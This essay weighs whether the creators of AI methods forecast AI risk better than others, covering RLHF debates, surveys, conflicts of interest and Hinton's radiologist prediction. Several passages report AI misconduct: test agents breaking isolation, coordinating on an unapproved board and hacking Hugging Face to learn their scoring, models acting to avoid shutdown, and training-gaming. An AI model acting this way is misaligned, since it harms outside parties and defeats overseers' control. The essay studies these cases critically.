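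Christiano didn't claim that he could tell from the method how those problems would turn out. He wrote that people could make reasonable arguments about how RLHF would eventually fail, but would learn more by building the systems and studying them. One fear is that a model might behave well only to get through training, and pursue other aims afterwards. Christiano called the chance of this happening despite simple countermeasures "a completely open empirical question". He thought the existing arguments made it plausible but couldn't justify a probability of 90 per cent rather than 50.

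Some safety researchers thought RLHF had done harm by making AI more useful and profitable, and so bringing dangerous systems closer. Christiano answered that RLHF had added little to profits so far, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that someone else would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled by this. In the comments he argued that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He thought its release was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano replied that comparisons he had seen between models trained with and without RLHF showed only a modest difference. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was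 easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

The disagreement between Habryka and Christiano shrank once they put numbers on it. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2 to 5 per cent of it. Christiano said he could probably agree with an increase of that size. He estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into building very powerful systems. In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

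In February 2023 Habryka thought that Microsoft's chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, was a test of how much RLHF mattered. Sydney behaved so badly that he called it economically unviable, and another commenter had guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, RLHF made the difference between a product that a company could sell and one it couldn't. But a reply pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF hadn't, which suggested that Microsoft had trained it poorly. We therefore can't tell from Sydney how much of the difference was due to RLHF.

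Christiano had worked on RLHF for years, so he had the advantage on the technical question of how far it changes a model's answers compared with other kinds of training. On the rest of the dispute, he and Habryka were guessing about investors, rival companies and what OpenAI would otherwise have released, and Christiano called his own estimates wild guesses. He also acknowledged that he had sometimes misjudged how his own research would go. His plans for applying RLHF to language models took about two and a half times as long as he had expected, and some of the more ambitious methods needed models roughly a hundred times larger than he had expected. These are ordinary errors for a researcher, and it is to his credit that he reported them. But they concern methods he was helping to develop, and the effect of RLHF on the race to build AI is much harder to judge.

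### Do people who build AI know the arguments about risk?

Creators and other AI researchers might still know more about the dangers if their work had led them to the research on risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether AI experts in general knew that research. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), and 111 (about 10 per cent) replied. He asked how well they knew certain terms from machine learning and AI safety, and how much they agreed with statements about risk.

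All of Field's respondents had at least a little knowledge of machine learning algorithms. But 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 58 per cent were equally unfamiliar with scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Field makes the gap look larger in the abstract by writing that only 21 per cent "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the body of the article, 21 per cent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. At least 37 per cent must have heard of it, since 63 per cent knew no more than the name.

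Respondents who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Other links were weaker. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one explains only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other.

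Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. His data fit that explanation, but they fit others equally well. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so their worry may have led them to the research. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also supported the survey. Safety researchers made up about 9 per cent of the sample, but there were probably only seven of them, fewer than that share suggests, because all nine average scores Field reports for them are sevenths rounded to two decimal places. A few worried specialists who know the terms can noticeably strengthen a correlation in a sample of this size.

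One part of the survey could have shown that reading about AI risk causes worry. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, three with warnings and one ordinary news story about AI, then asked for their opinions again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the texts had an effect. A few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for knowing the field, so the result doesn't refute his explanation, but it doesn't support it either. People can also have an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51 per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced systems.

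The survey does support Yampolskiy's complaint that people skilled in machine learning often know little about safety research. This is no reason to discount Hinton or Christiano, who both know the arguments.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

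In an independent investigation published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the unapproved message board that Hinton later mentioned to NDTV. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, more than to get the answers to the test.

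People who understood the training methods could have predicted this general kind of behavior. Researchers had warned for years that an agent trained to get high scores may go after the score instead of doing the task. But no one could have worked out from backpropagation or RLHF that hundreds of agents would cooperate and break into another company, or how they would communicate.

Huang is right that proper isolation would have stopped the attack, and a security engineer would have been more useful that week than the inventor of a learning rule. But to decide how strong the isolation should be, engineers need some idea of what the agents might try. OpenAI underestimated these agents even though it knew how it had trained them and which tools it had given them. METR's investigators, who had done none of the training, worked out afterwards what the agents had been doing by studying their behaviour,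 messages and reasoning.

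## Do creators agree, and do their interests explain their views?

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award, and all three have commented on the break-in at Hugging Face. Hinton compared it to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, according to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*. Bengio (2026) called the recent incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI" in *AI Is at a Turning Point*. LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about them. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the sandboxes (closed test environments) meant to hold them were leaky.

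### What the creators have said

Some creators have spoken about risk more recently than others. Bengio's latest warning is in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Christiano published *My views on "doom"* in April 2023, and Schmidhuber spoke to the *Guardian* in May 2023. Leike explained on X in May 2024 why he had left OpenAI. Stuart Dreyfus, who simplified the derivation of backpropagation in 1962, wrote *Mind over Machine* with his brother Hubert in 1986.

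| Creator | Method | Date | Statement | Employer or stake at the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Backpropagation | November 2026 | There is a "significant chance" that AI could exterminate humanity | Professor emeritus, University of Toronto | Kennedy |
| LeCun | Backpropagation | October 2026 | He isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity | Executive chairman of his own company, AMI Labs | Forlini |
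| Dreyfus | Backpropagation | 1986 | Computers that follow rules can't match the intuition of human experts | University of California, Berkeley | *Mind over Machine* |
| Christiano | RLHF | April 2023 | The chance of an AI takeover is 22 per cent | Alignment Research Center, a non-profit he founded | *My views on "doom"* |
| Leike | RLHF | May 2024 | Building machines smarter than people is inherently dangerous | Had just left OpenAI; joined Anthropic that month | Post on X |
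| Legg | RLHF | May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Google DeepMind, which he co-founded | Center for AI Safety |
| Amodei | RLHF | November 2026 | People could misuse AI to make biological weapons | Chief executive and co-founder of Anthropic | Kennedy |
| Bengio | Other methods | November 2026 | "We're racing towards huge dangers" | Université de Montréal; founder of the non-profit LawZero | CBS News |
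| Schmidhuber | Other methods | May 2023 | The rise of AI is inevitable, and people shouldn't fear it | King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, Saudi Arabia; IDSIA | *Guardian* |

Six of these nine people warn of serious danger, and LeCun and Schmidhuber are reassuring. The ninth, Dreyfus, wrote a book about what computers can do, not whether they are dangerous. The majority is weaker evidence than it looks, because Christiano, Leike, Legg and Amodei all worked on the same paper, and safety was one of its aims. The table also leaves out Werbos, Amari, Knox and Stone, whose opinions could change the balance.

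Ranking these people by their numbers would be a mistake, because the numbers can be for different events. In a single post, Christiano gave a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover and a 46 per cent chance that humanity will irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Comparing his takeover figure with Hinton's 10 per cent for extinction within a decade would not show which of them is more worried.

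Hinton has also given more than one figure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In an online supplement, *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, they report that Hinton's "independent personal assessment" of the odds of AI killing everyone is over 50 per cent. The word "independent" suggests that he lowers the figure in public to allow for people who disagree with him. If so, his public estimate already takes LeCun's opinion into account, and a listener who lowers it again because of LeCun counts that opinion twice.

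### Where Hinton and LeCun part

Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun thinks large language models are a dead end. His reasons, according to The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, are that a language model predicts the most likely next word and has no lasting memory of its interactions, whereas he believes real intelligence starts with action, not words. He accepts that these models are becoming very good at writing code, but says this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all".

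He was milder at the VivaTech conference in June 2026, where he said that building better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). His company is building world models instead. These learn from cameras, robots and other sensors to predict what will happen next, and choose actions by their predicted results.

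Hinton expects faster progress. In August 2026 he said that AI would be smarter than people at everything within "the next few to 20 years", then added "probably less", according to The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology's risk to jobs*. A month later he told the BBC that his estimate was once 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and is now perhaps 10 or fewer, according to Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026).

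Even if LeCun is right about language models, that doesn't show that people are safe. He told the VivaTech audience that his own approach might go "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". So both men think machines may become as intelligent as people, but they disagree about which kind of machine will and how soon. If LeCun is right, there is more time to prepare, and some of today's safety research concerns the wrong kind of system.

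They also disagree about whether AI systems will try to take control. Hinton told Kennedy that a superintelligent system could "easily get rid of us" if it saw people as an obstacle to its goals. His reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with many different goals would seek power as a means to achieve them. LeCun rejects this because he thinks systems won't want power unless somebody builds in that desire.

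LeCun's remark that the agents did exactly what they had been asked to do fits his view, but nobody asked them to break into another company. METR found that they seemed to be trying to learn how their test was scored. Hinton expects trouble to begin this way, with a harmful step towards an ordinary goal. Still, breaking into a server to learn about a test is much less than trying to take permanent control. Some behaviour in Anthropic's models is closer to what Hinton fears. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* says that the prospectus Anthropic issued in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, describes "self-preserving" behaviour by some models to avoid being shut down.

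LeCun is confident that designers can build in limits. He calls the recent incidents "totally preventable", and AMI Labs says its systems will be "controllable and safe". World models are one possible way to do this, since a system that predicts the results of its actions could reject any plan it predicts would break a rule. That would work as long as the predictions were accurate and somebody had written the right rules.

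Small errors could still matter a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system considers 10,000 plans, 40 of them harmful, and its predictions catch 95 per cent of the harmful ones. Two harmful plans get through. If they do harm by taking a short cut, they may also score highest, in which case the system will choose one of them. The reward models that Gao and colleagues studied failed in a similar way.

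Hinton's proposal is less developed. International Business Times' *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* reports that he wants developers to make AI systems that "really care about us", as a mother cares for her child, and that keep caring even if they can change their own programming. Researchers have no reliable method for doing this. Hinton and LeCun therefore agree that designers have to shape what AI systems aim for, but LeCun thinks competent engineering will be enough, while Hinton thinks people haven't put nearly enough effort into finding out how to do it.

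LeCun's account of the incidents weakens his own case. He has argued that only extremely careless engineers would leave out obvious safeguards, but he told Forlini that the sandboxes were "horribly designed" and that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, some of the world's best-funded laboratories employ such engineers.

### The August panel

On 5 August 2026 Hinton shared a stage in Las Vegas with Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng. Li, a professor at Stanford, created ImageNet, an image database that played a large part in the AI boom of the 2010s. Ng used to run Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and co-founded Coursera, which sells online courses. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) describes the discussion in detail.

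Hinton, Ng and Li all accepted that AI creates cybersecurity risks. Hinton described research at the University of Toronto on a computer worm that uses language models to find new security flaws as it spreads, whereas an ordinary worm looks for the same flaw everywhere. Ng objected mainly to the story that AI is becoming "a separate species that could take over the world". Li called AI a tool and asked for "science, not science fiction".

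As with LeCun, much of the disagreement was about how capable AI will become. Ng said that people have built up context over decades of conversation and experience, and that he sees no plausible path for AI to catch up "for many decades". His evidence was that AI, when asked for ideas, may offer one or two decent ones and several ridiculous ones. This is a fair observation about AI in 2026, but weak evidence about what it will be able to do twenty years later.

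They also disagreed about jobs. Hinton said paralegal work was "more or less disappearing", but Buntz points out that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics predicts flat growth for paralegals through 2034. Ng mentioned a survey by a chief executive he knew, in which AI had replaced only 1.4 per cent of laid-off workers. In a Gallup study, 1 per cent of workers who were unemployed after a layoff blamed AI or automation. These figures count against Hinton's claim about the present, but not his forecast.

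Hinton did take the economics seriously. According to The Current, he said that if doctors and nurses became more efficient, people would use more health care, whereas demand for call centres is less elastic, so jobs there are more likely to disappear. This is the same point about demand as in the translators' example, and it does not draw on his work on neural networks.

### What the split is evidence of

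One reading of the split is that creators have no special insight into catastrophic risk. If inventing these methods let people see where AI was heading, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun ought to agree. Suppose that each of them independently answers yes or no to whether AI seriously threatens human survival. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that they split two to one is

1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³ = 0.27

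If they are only guessing, with a 50 per cent chance each, it is

1 − 0.5³ − 0.5³ = 0.75

A split is therefore almost three times as likely if they are guessing as if they are nearly always right. But if each has a 70 per cent chance of being right, they split 63 per cent of the time, almost as often as if they were guessing. The disagreement makes it unlikely that creators reliably know the answer, but they could still be somewhat better judges than other people.

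Yudkowsky and Soares offer another reading in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*. They say that experts in a mature technical field don't normally disagree this much about how a machine works, so the split shows that AI is an immature field. By comparison, they think roughly all the scientists in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would have said that a global nuclear war carried a substantial risk of catastrophe. (This is their guess, not a survey.)

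Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the lack of consensus in AI should worry people. In most fields, they say, immaturity is reassuring, because people can't build a dangerous machine before they understand it. Nobody was close to making a nuclear weapon while physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter. AI companies, however, grow their systems by training and don't understand how those systems work inside. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to physicists who grow larger and larger bombs while still disagreeing about how the bombs work.

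They are right that disagreement among experts isn't evidence of safety, and they admit that it doesn't prove their book's thesis either. Their reading is also consistent with the first, since even the most accomplished researchers in an immature field may lack insight. But immaturity explains only part of the disagreement. A complete theory of neural networks might settle whether language models can reach human-level intelligence, but Hinton and LeCun also disagree about whether companies will contain their agents properly, which such a theory wouldn't settle.

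Yudkowsky and Soares are less fair when they write that those who dismiss the concerns offer little counterargument. LeCun has argued that language models are limited, that systems won't seek power by themselves and that engineers can contain them. His arguments may be wrong, but readers can examine them. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves recommend examining both sides' arguments, and they regard explanations of why experts disagree as an afterthought.

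### Which came first, the view or the interest

Many people explain the creators' disagreement by their interests. It helps to know whether a creator's interest or opinion came first, because an interest can't have caused an opinion the creator already held, though it can make the creator slower to give that opinion up.

Hinton said in 2023 that he wanted to talk about AI safety without worrying about how it affected Google's business. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* quotes him as saying, "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that." He was admitting that a salary can affect what a researcher says in public, which is also a reason to be cautious about Legg's and Amodei's statements.

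Hinton still had a financial interest in AI after he left Google. Fortune reported in May 2023 that he had invested in Cohere, which develops language models. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, and he complained of fearmongering "detached from the reality" of what the models could do. Hinton's investment would probably do better if the public believed Gomez, so it can't explain his warnings. In the same article, Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, made much the same criticism as Whittaker, that Hinton hadn't spoken out during his decade at the company. That criticism doesn't bear on whether his later warnings are true.

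LeCun rejected fears about AI in 2015, when he worked for Facebook, and he still rejects them now that he has his own company, AMI Labs. He has had an interest in reassuring people throughout, so the timing of his statements doesn't show whether that interest influenced him. It is easier to test whether his interests influenced his opinion of language models. Observer reports that AMI Labs grew out of a project inside Meta, and that conditions for the project became less favourable as Meta focused on catching up with its competitors. LeCun left in late 2025, and AMI Labs then raised $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos.

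LeCun was therefore already working on an alternative before he had a company that would gain from one, but he has a stake in it now. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he warned of a "big bubble explosion" at AI laboratories in the same months that he was raising money for his own.

Fortune noted in 2023 that Bengio was the only one of the three who hadn't taken a job with a technology giant. He told its reporter that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, but described himself as more optimistic than Hinton. In 2025 he founded LawZero to develop AI that is safe by design. The Straits Times' *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology* reports that Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million in September 2026. LawZero depends on governments taking the danger seriously, so Bengio now also has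 an interest in raising alarm, though his concerns predate LawZero.

### The chief executive who wants to slow down

Amodei was writing about the dangers of AI in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic, so the company can't be the source of his worry. In September 2026 he wrote that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. About six weeks later Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The sale raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026).

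The Korea Times' *Anthropic files for potentially biggest IPO ever despite CEO's AI risk warning* (2026) reports that the seven founders together own nearly 500 million shares, worth about $48 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. The founders also control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. They include Tom Brown, another co-author of the 2017 paper on RLHF.

A slower pace could reduce Anthropic's sales, which suggests that Amodei is sincere in recommending it. But if every company slowed down together, those in the lead would probably stay there. Amodei proposed three steps, and Mediafax reports that Anthropic promised to take the first, bringing in outside evaluators, unilaterally. That step doesn't in itself slow development. The second step, coordinating the pace of development, requires the cooperation of Anthropic's rivals. This order may be reasonable, since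 a company that slows down alone may only fall behind, but it means that Amodei has not yet had to give up much to follow his own recommendations.

Critics also say that warnings like his advertise the product, because a machine that could destroy the world must be powerful. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by legendary computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton*, reports that unnamed critics see the companies' disclosures about their agents' break-ins as part of a marketing campaign. Buntz reports that Ng instead accuses the companies of frightening people to "drive laws that crack down on open-weight models", which anyone can download and run. Huang has joked that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it".

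LeCun, who has no sympathy for the warnings, told Forlini that when Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, say that AI could kill everyone, it is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Anthropic's share sale doesn't settle whether he or the critics are right. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned investors in its prospectus that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors bought the shares anyway, but that doesn't mean the warning attracted them. Securities law also requires companies to tell buyers what could go wrong, so the passage is poor evidence of either honesty or salesmanship.

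Anthropic's interest is clearer in what it concludes from the danger. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* says the prospectus suggests that Anthropic is best placed to deal with the risk. Someone who believes AI is dangerous could just as well conclude that Anthropic should stop building it. Hinton told Kennedy it was good that Anthropic was giving warnings, but he wasn't convinced by its argument that it should keep building AI in case China gets there first.

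### What a motive can show

Creators also have motives besides money. In a 2023 essay, Bengio discussed why AI researchers, himself included, resist the thought that their work could be harmful. People want to feel good about what they do, and someone who has spent decades on a technology has a strong reason not to see it as a threat. If Bengio is right, creators should tend to understate the risks, and those who are alarmed have overcome a bias that LeCun may still have.

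LeCun explains his opponents psychologically too. He told Forlini that people in AI laboratories who follow effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and has long worried about AI, suffer from "paranoia". Hinton prefers a financial explanation. Tom's Guide reports him saying that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Altman understand the risks but would "rather have the money". All these explanations could be true of some people. But Bengio's can be used to dismiss any reassurance as denial, and LeCun's to dismiss any warning as paranoia, so a listener can't use either to judge who is right. Hinton also has a large personal stake by now in being the man who gave the warning, which he might find hard to give up.

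Knowing a speaker's motive can help us judge how much a statement is worth as evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the head of an AI company would reassure the public 90 per cent of the time if AI were safe and 80 per cent of the time if it were dangerous, and would otherwise give a warning. His reassurance multiplies a listener's odds that AI is dangerous by 0.8 / 0.9, which lowers them by about a tenth, so it is still weak evidence that AI is safe. His warning multiplies the odds by 0.2 / 0.1, which doubles them.

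If warnings were good for business, his reassurance would be the statement worth noticing instead. Amodei's interests give him reasons both to warn and to reassure, and nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell which are stronger, so a listener can't judge from his shares how far to trust him. She can learn more by checking whether Anthropic slows down when its rivals agree to do the same.

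## Do creators forecast better than other people?

A creator's motives are hard to judge from outside, but anyone can compare an old prediction with what happened. According to Dina, Huang did this in his interview with Klein, citing Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists as a prediction that had proved wrong. It is the best-known forecast by any creator of an AI method, and it takes some care to assess.

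### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton made the prediction at a 2016 conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. Data Skeptic quotes him comparing a radiologist to "the coyote that's already over the edge of the cliff". He said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. The New Republic also quotes a qualification that many retellings leave out: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

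The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Hinton spoke with extraordinary confidence and that Bengio and Richard Sutton, who were on stage with him, didn't object. But in a June 2026 interview with Big Technology, transcribed as *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton said he hadn't thought of it as a public statement, "just a lecture at a hospital". He may well have said it both on stage and at a hospital.

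Hinton's remark combined a forecast about machines with advice about careers. *Fool's Expertise* (Cantrill, 2026) overstates it as a prediction that radiology would cease to exist by 2021.

The advice was bad. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that in 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology, and vacancy rates were also at a record high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48 per cent more than in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, puts the 2025 average at $571,000. In 2026 hospitals offered 1,241 posts and filled 97.6 per cent of them, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026). Eadicicco (2026), in *This job has become the ultimate case study*, reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects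 employment in radiology to grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations.

*Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) cites a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technicians do a different job from radiologists, so the shortage doesn't test Hinton's claim, though an increase in scans could explain it.

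Some students seem to have listened to the predictions. The physician who wrote the New Republic article knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of them.

Hinton's forecast about the machines has held up better. In 2017 researchers released a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By February 2026, 1,041 of the 1,357 AI medical devices that American regulators had approved were for radiology. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, has gone further than most in saying, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." He is quoted in AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, which is critical of his view.

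But most of these models detect a single condition in a single type of scan, and Works in Progress reports that their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose data they weren't trained on. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) compared radiologists with five general-purpose models, including GPT-5, on 50 difficult cases, and the radiologists did better on every type of scan. Developers have since released much stronger models, so this result doesn't show how large the gap was in late 2026.

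The ten-year version of Hinton's forecast came due in November 2026. One commenter in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* took it to mean that deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely by then, leaving aside any law that requires a physician. Hinton was wrong by that standard. El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* credits him with foreseeing that AI would match or beat doctors at reading some images. He was right about that easier claim, though perhaps only narrowly, because he had said it was completely obvious that it would happen within five years.

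### Why the prediction failed

Hinton gives two main reasons. He hadn't allowed for elastic demand, meaning that doctors order more scans when each one costs less to read. He also knew too little about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former student who didn't much like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans. Hinton now says he was "way early", but he still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he had earlier told the *New York Times* he had concentrated too much on image analysis.

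His explanation can be put into numbers. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. Suppose AI took over all of that, and the rest of the work grew in line with the number of scans. Each radiologist could then handle

1 / (1 − 0.36) = 1.56

times as many scans, so hospitals would need just as many radiologists if scanning rose by 56 per cent. Between 2000 and 2008, while hospitals were replacing film with faster digital systems, the use of imaging among insured Americans rose by 60 per cent. A reader of Works in Progress objected that the 2012 study counted meals as part of the working day, along with teaching and surgical procedures that many radiologists don't do. If the true share is 60 per cent, scanning would have to rise by 150 per cent, and the jobs look much less safe.

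There was also evidence before 2016 that a machine could find more abnormalities without helping patients. A study of 43 American clinics between 1998 and 2002 compared those that adopted an early form of computer-aided mammography with those that didn't. Doctors who used it performed 20 per cent more biopsies and found no more cancer. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can still slow radiologists down, because somebody has to sort the true detections from the false ones.

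Cantrill thinks Hinton failed because he was speaking far outside his field. Gans says, more precisely, that the prediction about diagnosis was within Hinton's expertise but the advice about training wasn't. Most of the evidence supports this distinction, which Ballantyne also makes. Gans and two other economists studied what radiologists do for their book *Prediction Machines* and concluded that people would keep five roles in medical imaging, at least in the short and medium term. Their forecast was more accurate than Hinton's, but it was also safer because it left open whether radiologists would fill those roles.

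Still, straying outside his field can't fully explain Hinton's error. He was also too confident about the part of the forecast he knew best, how soon neural networks would read scans better than radiologists.

### LeCun on what language models can't do

LeCun's best-known failed predictions erred in the opposite direction. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you push a table, an object on it will obviously move too, but that no text explains this. He said a model trained only on text would therefore never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year ChatGPT could answer such questions correctly, which counts against his claim about what a machine could learn from text. LeCun can reply that a model may produce the right words without understanding tables.

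In 2023 he offered a mathematical argument that language models were "doomed". They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 0.001 chance of making an answer wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 90 per cent of the time, but one of 10,000 tokens is correct less than once in 20,000 attempts. LeCun said nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

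The algebra is right, but it assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. By 2025 developers were using reinforcement learning to train models that worked through problems at great length and often corrected their own errors. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. These models still produced their answers one token at a time. LeCun's claim could be defended by counting the new training as a major redesign, but it would then tell us very little about future models. He knew the method as well as anyone but made a wrong assumption about how finished systems would behave.

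At Davos in January 2025 he also predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the current kind, at least as the central component of an AI system. The prediction can't be scored yet because its deadline is January 2030.

LeCun has had successes too. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake, in which learning without human-supplied labels was the bulk, learning from labelled examples the icing, and reinforcement learning the cherry on top. Developers later built language models in roughly those proportions, first training them to predict enormous amounts of unlabelled text and then adding the other two kinds of learning. His comparison was an excellent guide to the next six or seven years, though reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training.

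### The long bet, and some shorter ones

The pioneers' greatest success was neural networks. Mitchell, in *Machine Learning*, dates their return to 2012, when Hinton and his students beat the best computer vision methods. In a contest based on ImageNet, their network put the right label among its five guesses for about 85 per cent of the images, compared with 74 per cent for the runner-up. The University of Toronto's *U of T’s Geoffrey Hinton* describes how such networks later overtook traditional AI on almost every benchmark.

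This forecast is hard to judge because the pioneers backed an approach without committing to a date. Hinton admits he didn't foresee the pace. The title of the University of Toronto article gives his view that AI would surpass the brain but that getting jokes could take time. That took until about 2023, when a chatbot's explanation of one of his jokes was reportedly among the things that alarmed him. So Hinton underestimated AI nearly everywhere except in hospitals, where he expected too much of it.

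The creators of RLHF also have a mixed record. In February 2022 Christiano gave about an 8 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky, who has never created a widely used training method, had said at least 16 per cent. Models did reach that standard, which favoured Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of two. This is only one question, and Christiano had thought harder about the details, but it was a technical one about the kind of system he had helped to develop.

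Amodei erred the other way in March 2025, when he said AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Six months later that wasn't true of the software industry, though he said in the autumn that it was true inside Anthropic. As with the forecast about radiologists, a creator had seen up close what the technology could do and expected everyone else to adopt it sooner than they did.

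### What studies of groups have found

Anecdotes like these are easy to cherry-pick, so studies that fixed their questions in advance or collected every prediction they could find are better evidence. None of these studies looked at creators as a group.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the most famous study of expert forecasting. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics professionally, and compared them with what happened. The experts did little better than simple rules such as assuming that present trends would continue. Those the media sought out most tended to do worse than their less well-known colleagues. One likely reason is that producers prefer guests with a single bold idea, and such people were also worse forecasters. Tetlock's experts weren't engineers or famous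 for inventing anything, so the finding applies only loosely to AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton. It is still a reason not to assume that a well-known forecaster must be a good one.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 AI predictions going back to 1950 in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and over a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and people still repeat this.

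Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rests on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, pointed out that the published data didn't separate the two. The column they had read as making that distinction seems to have recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error. Their study still shows that confident people have been giving incompatible dates for a very long time, which is a reason for caution but doesn't show whether experts forecast better.

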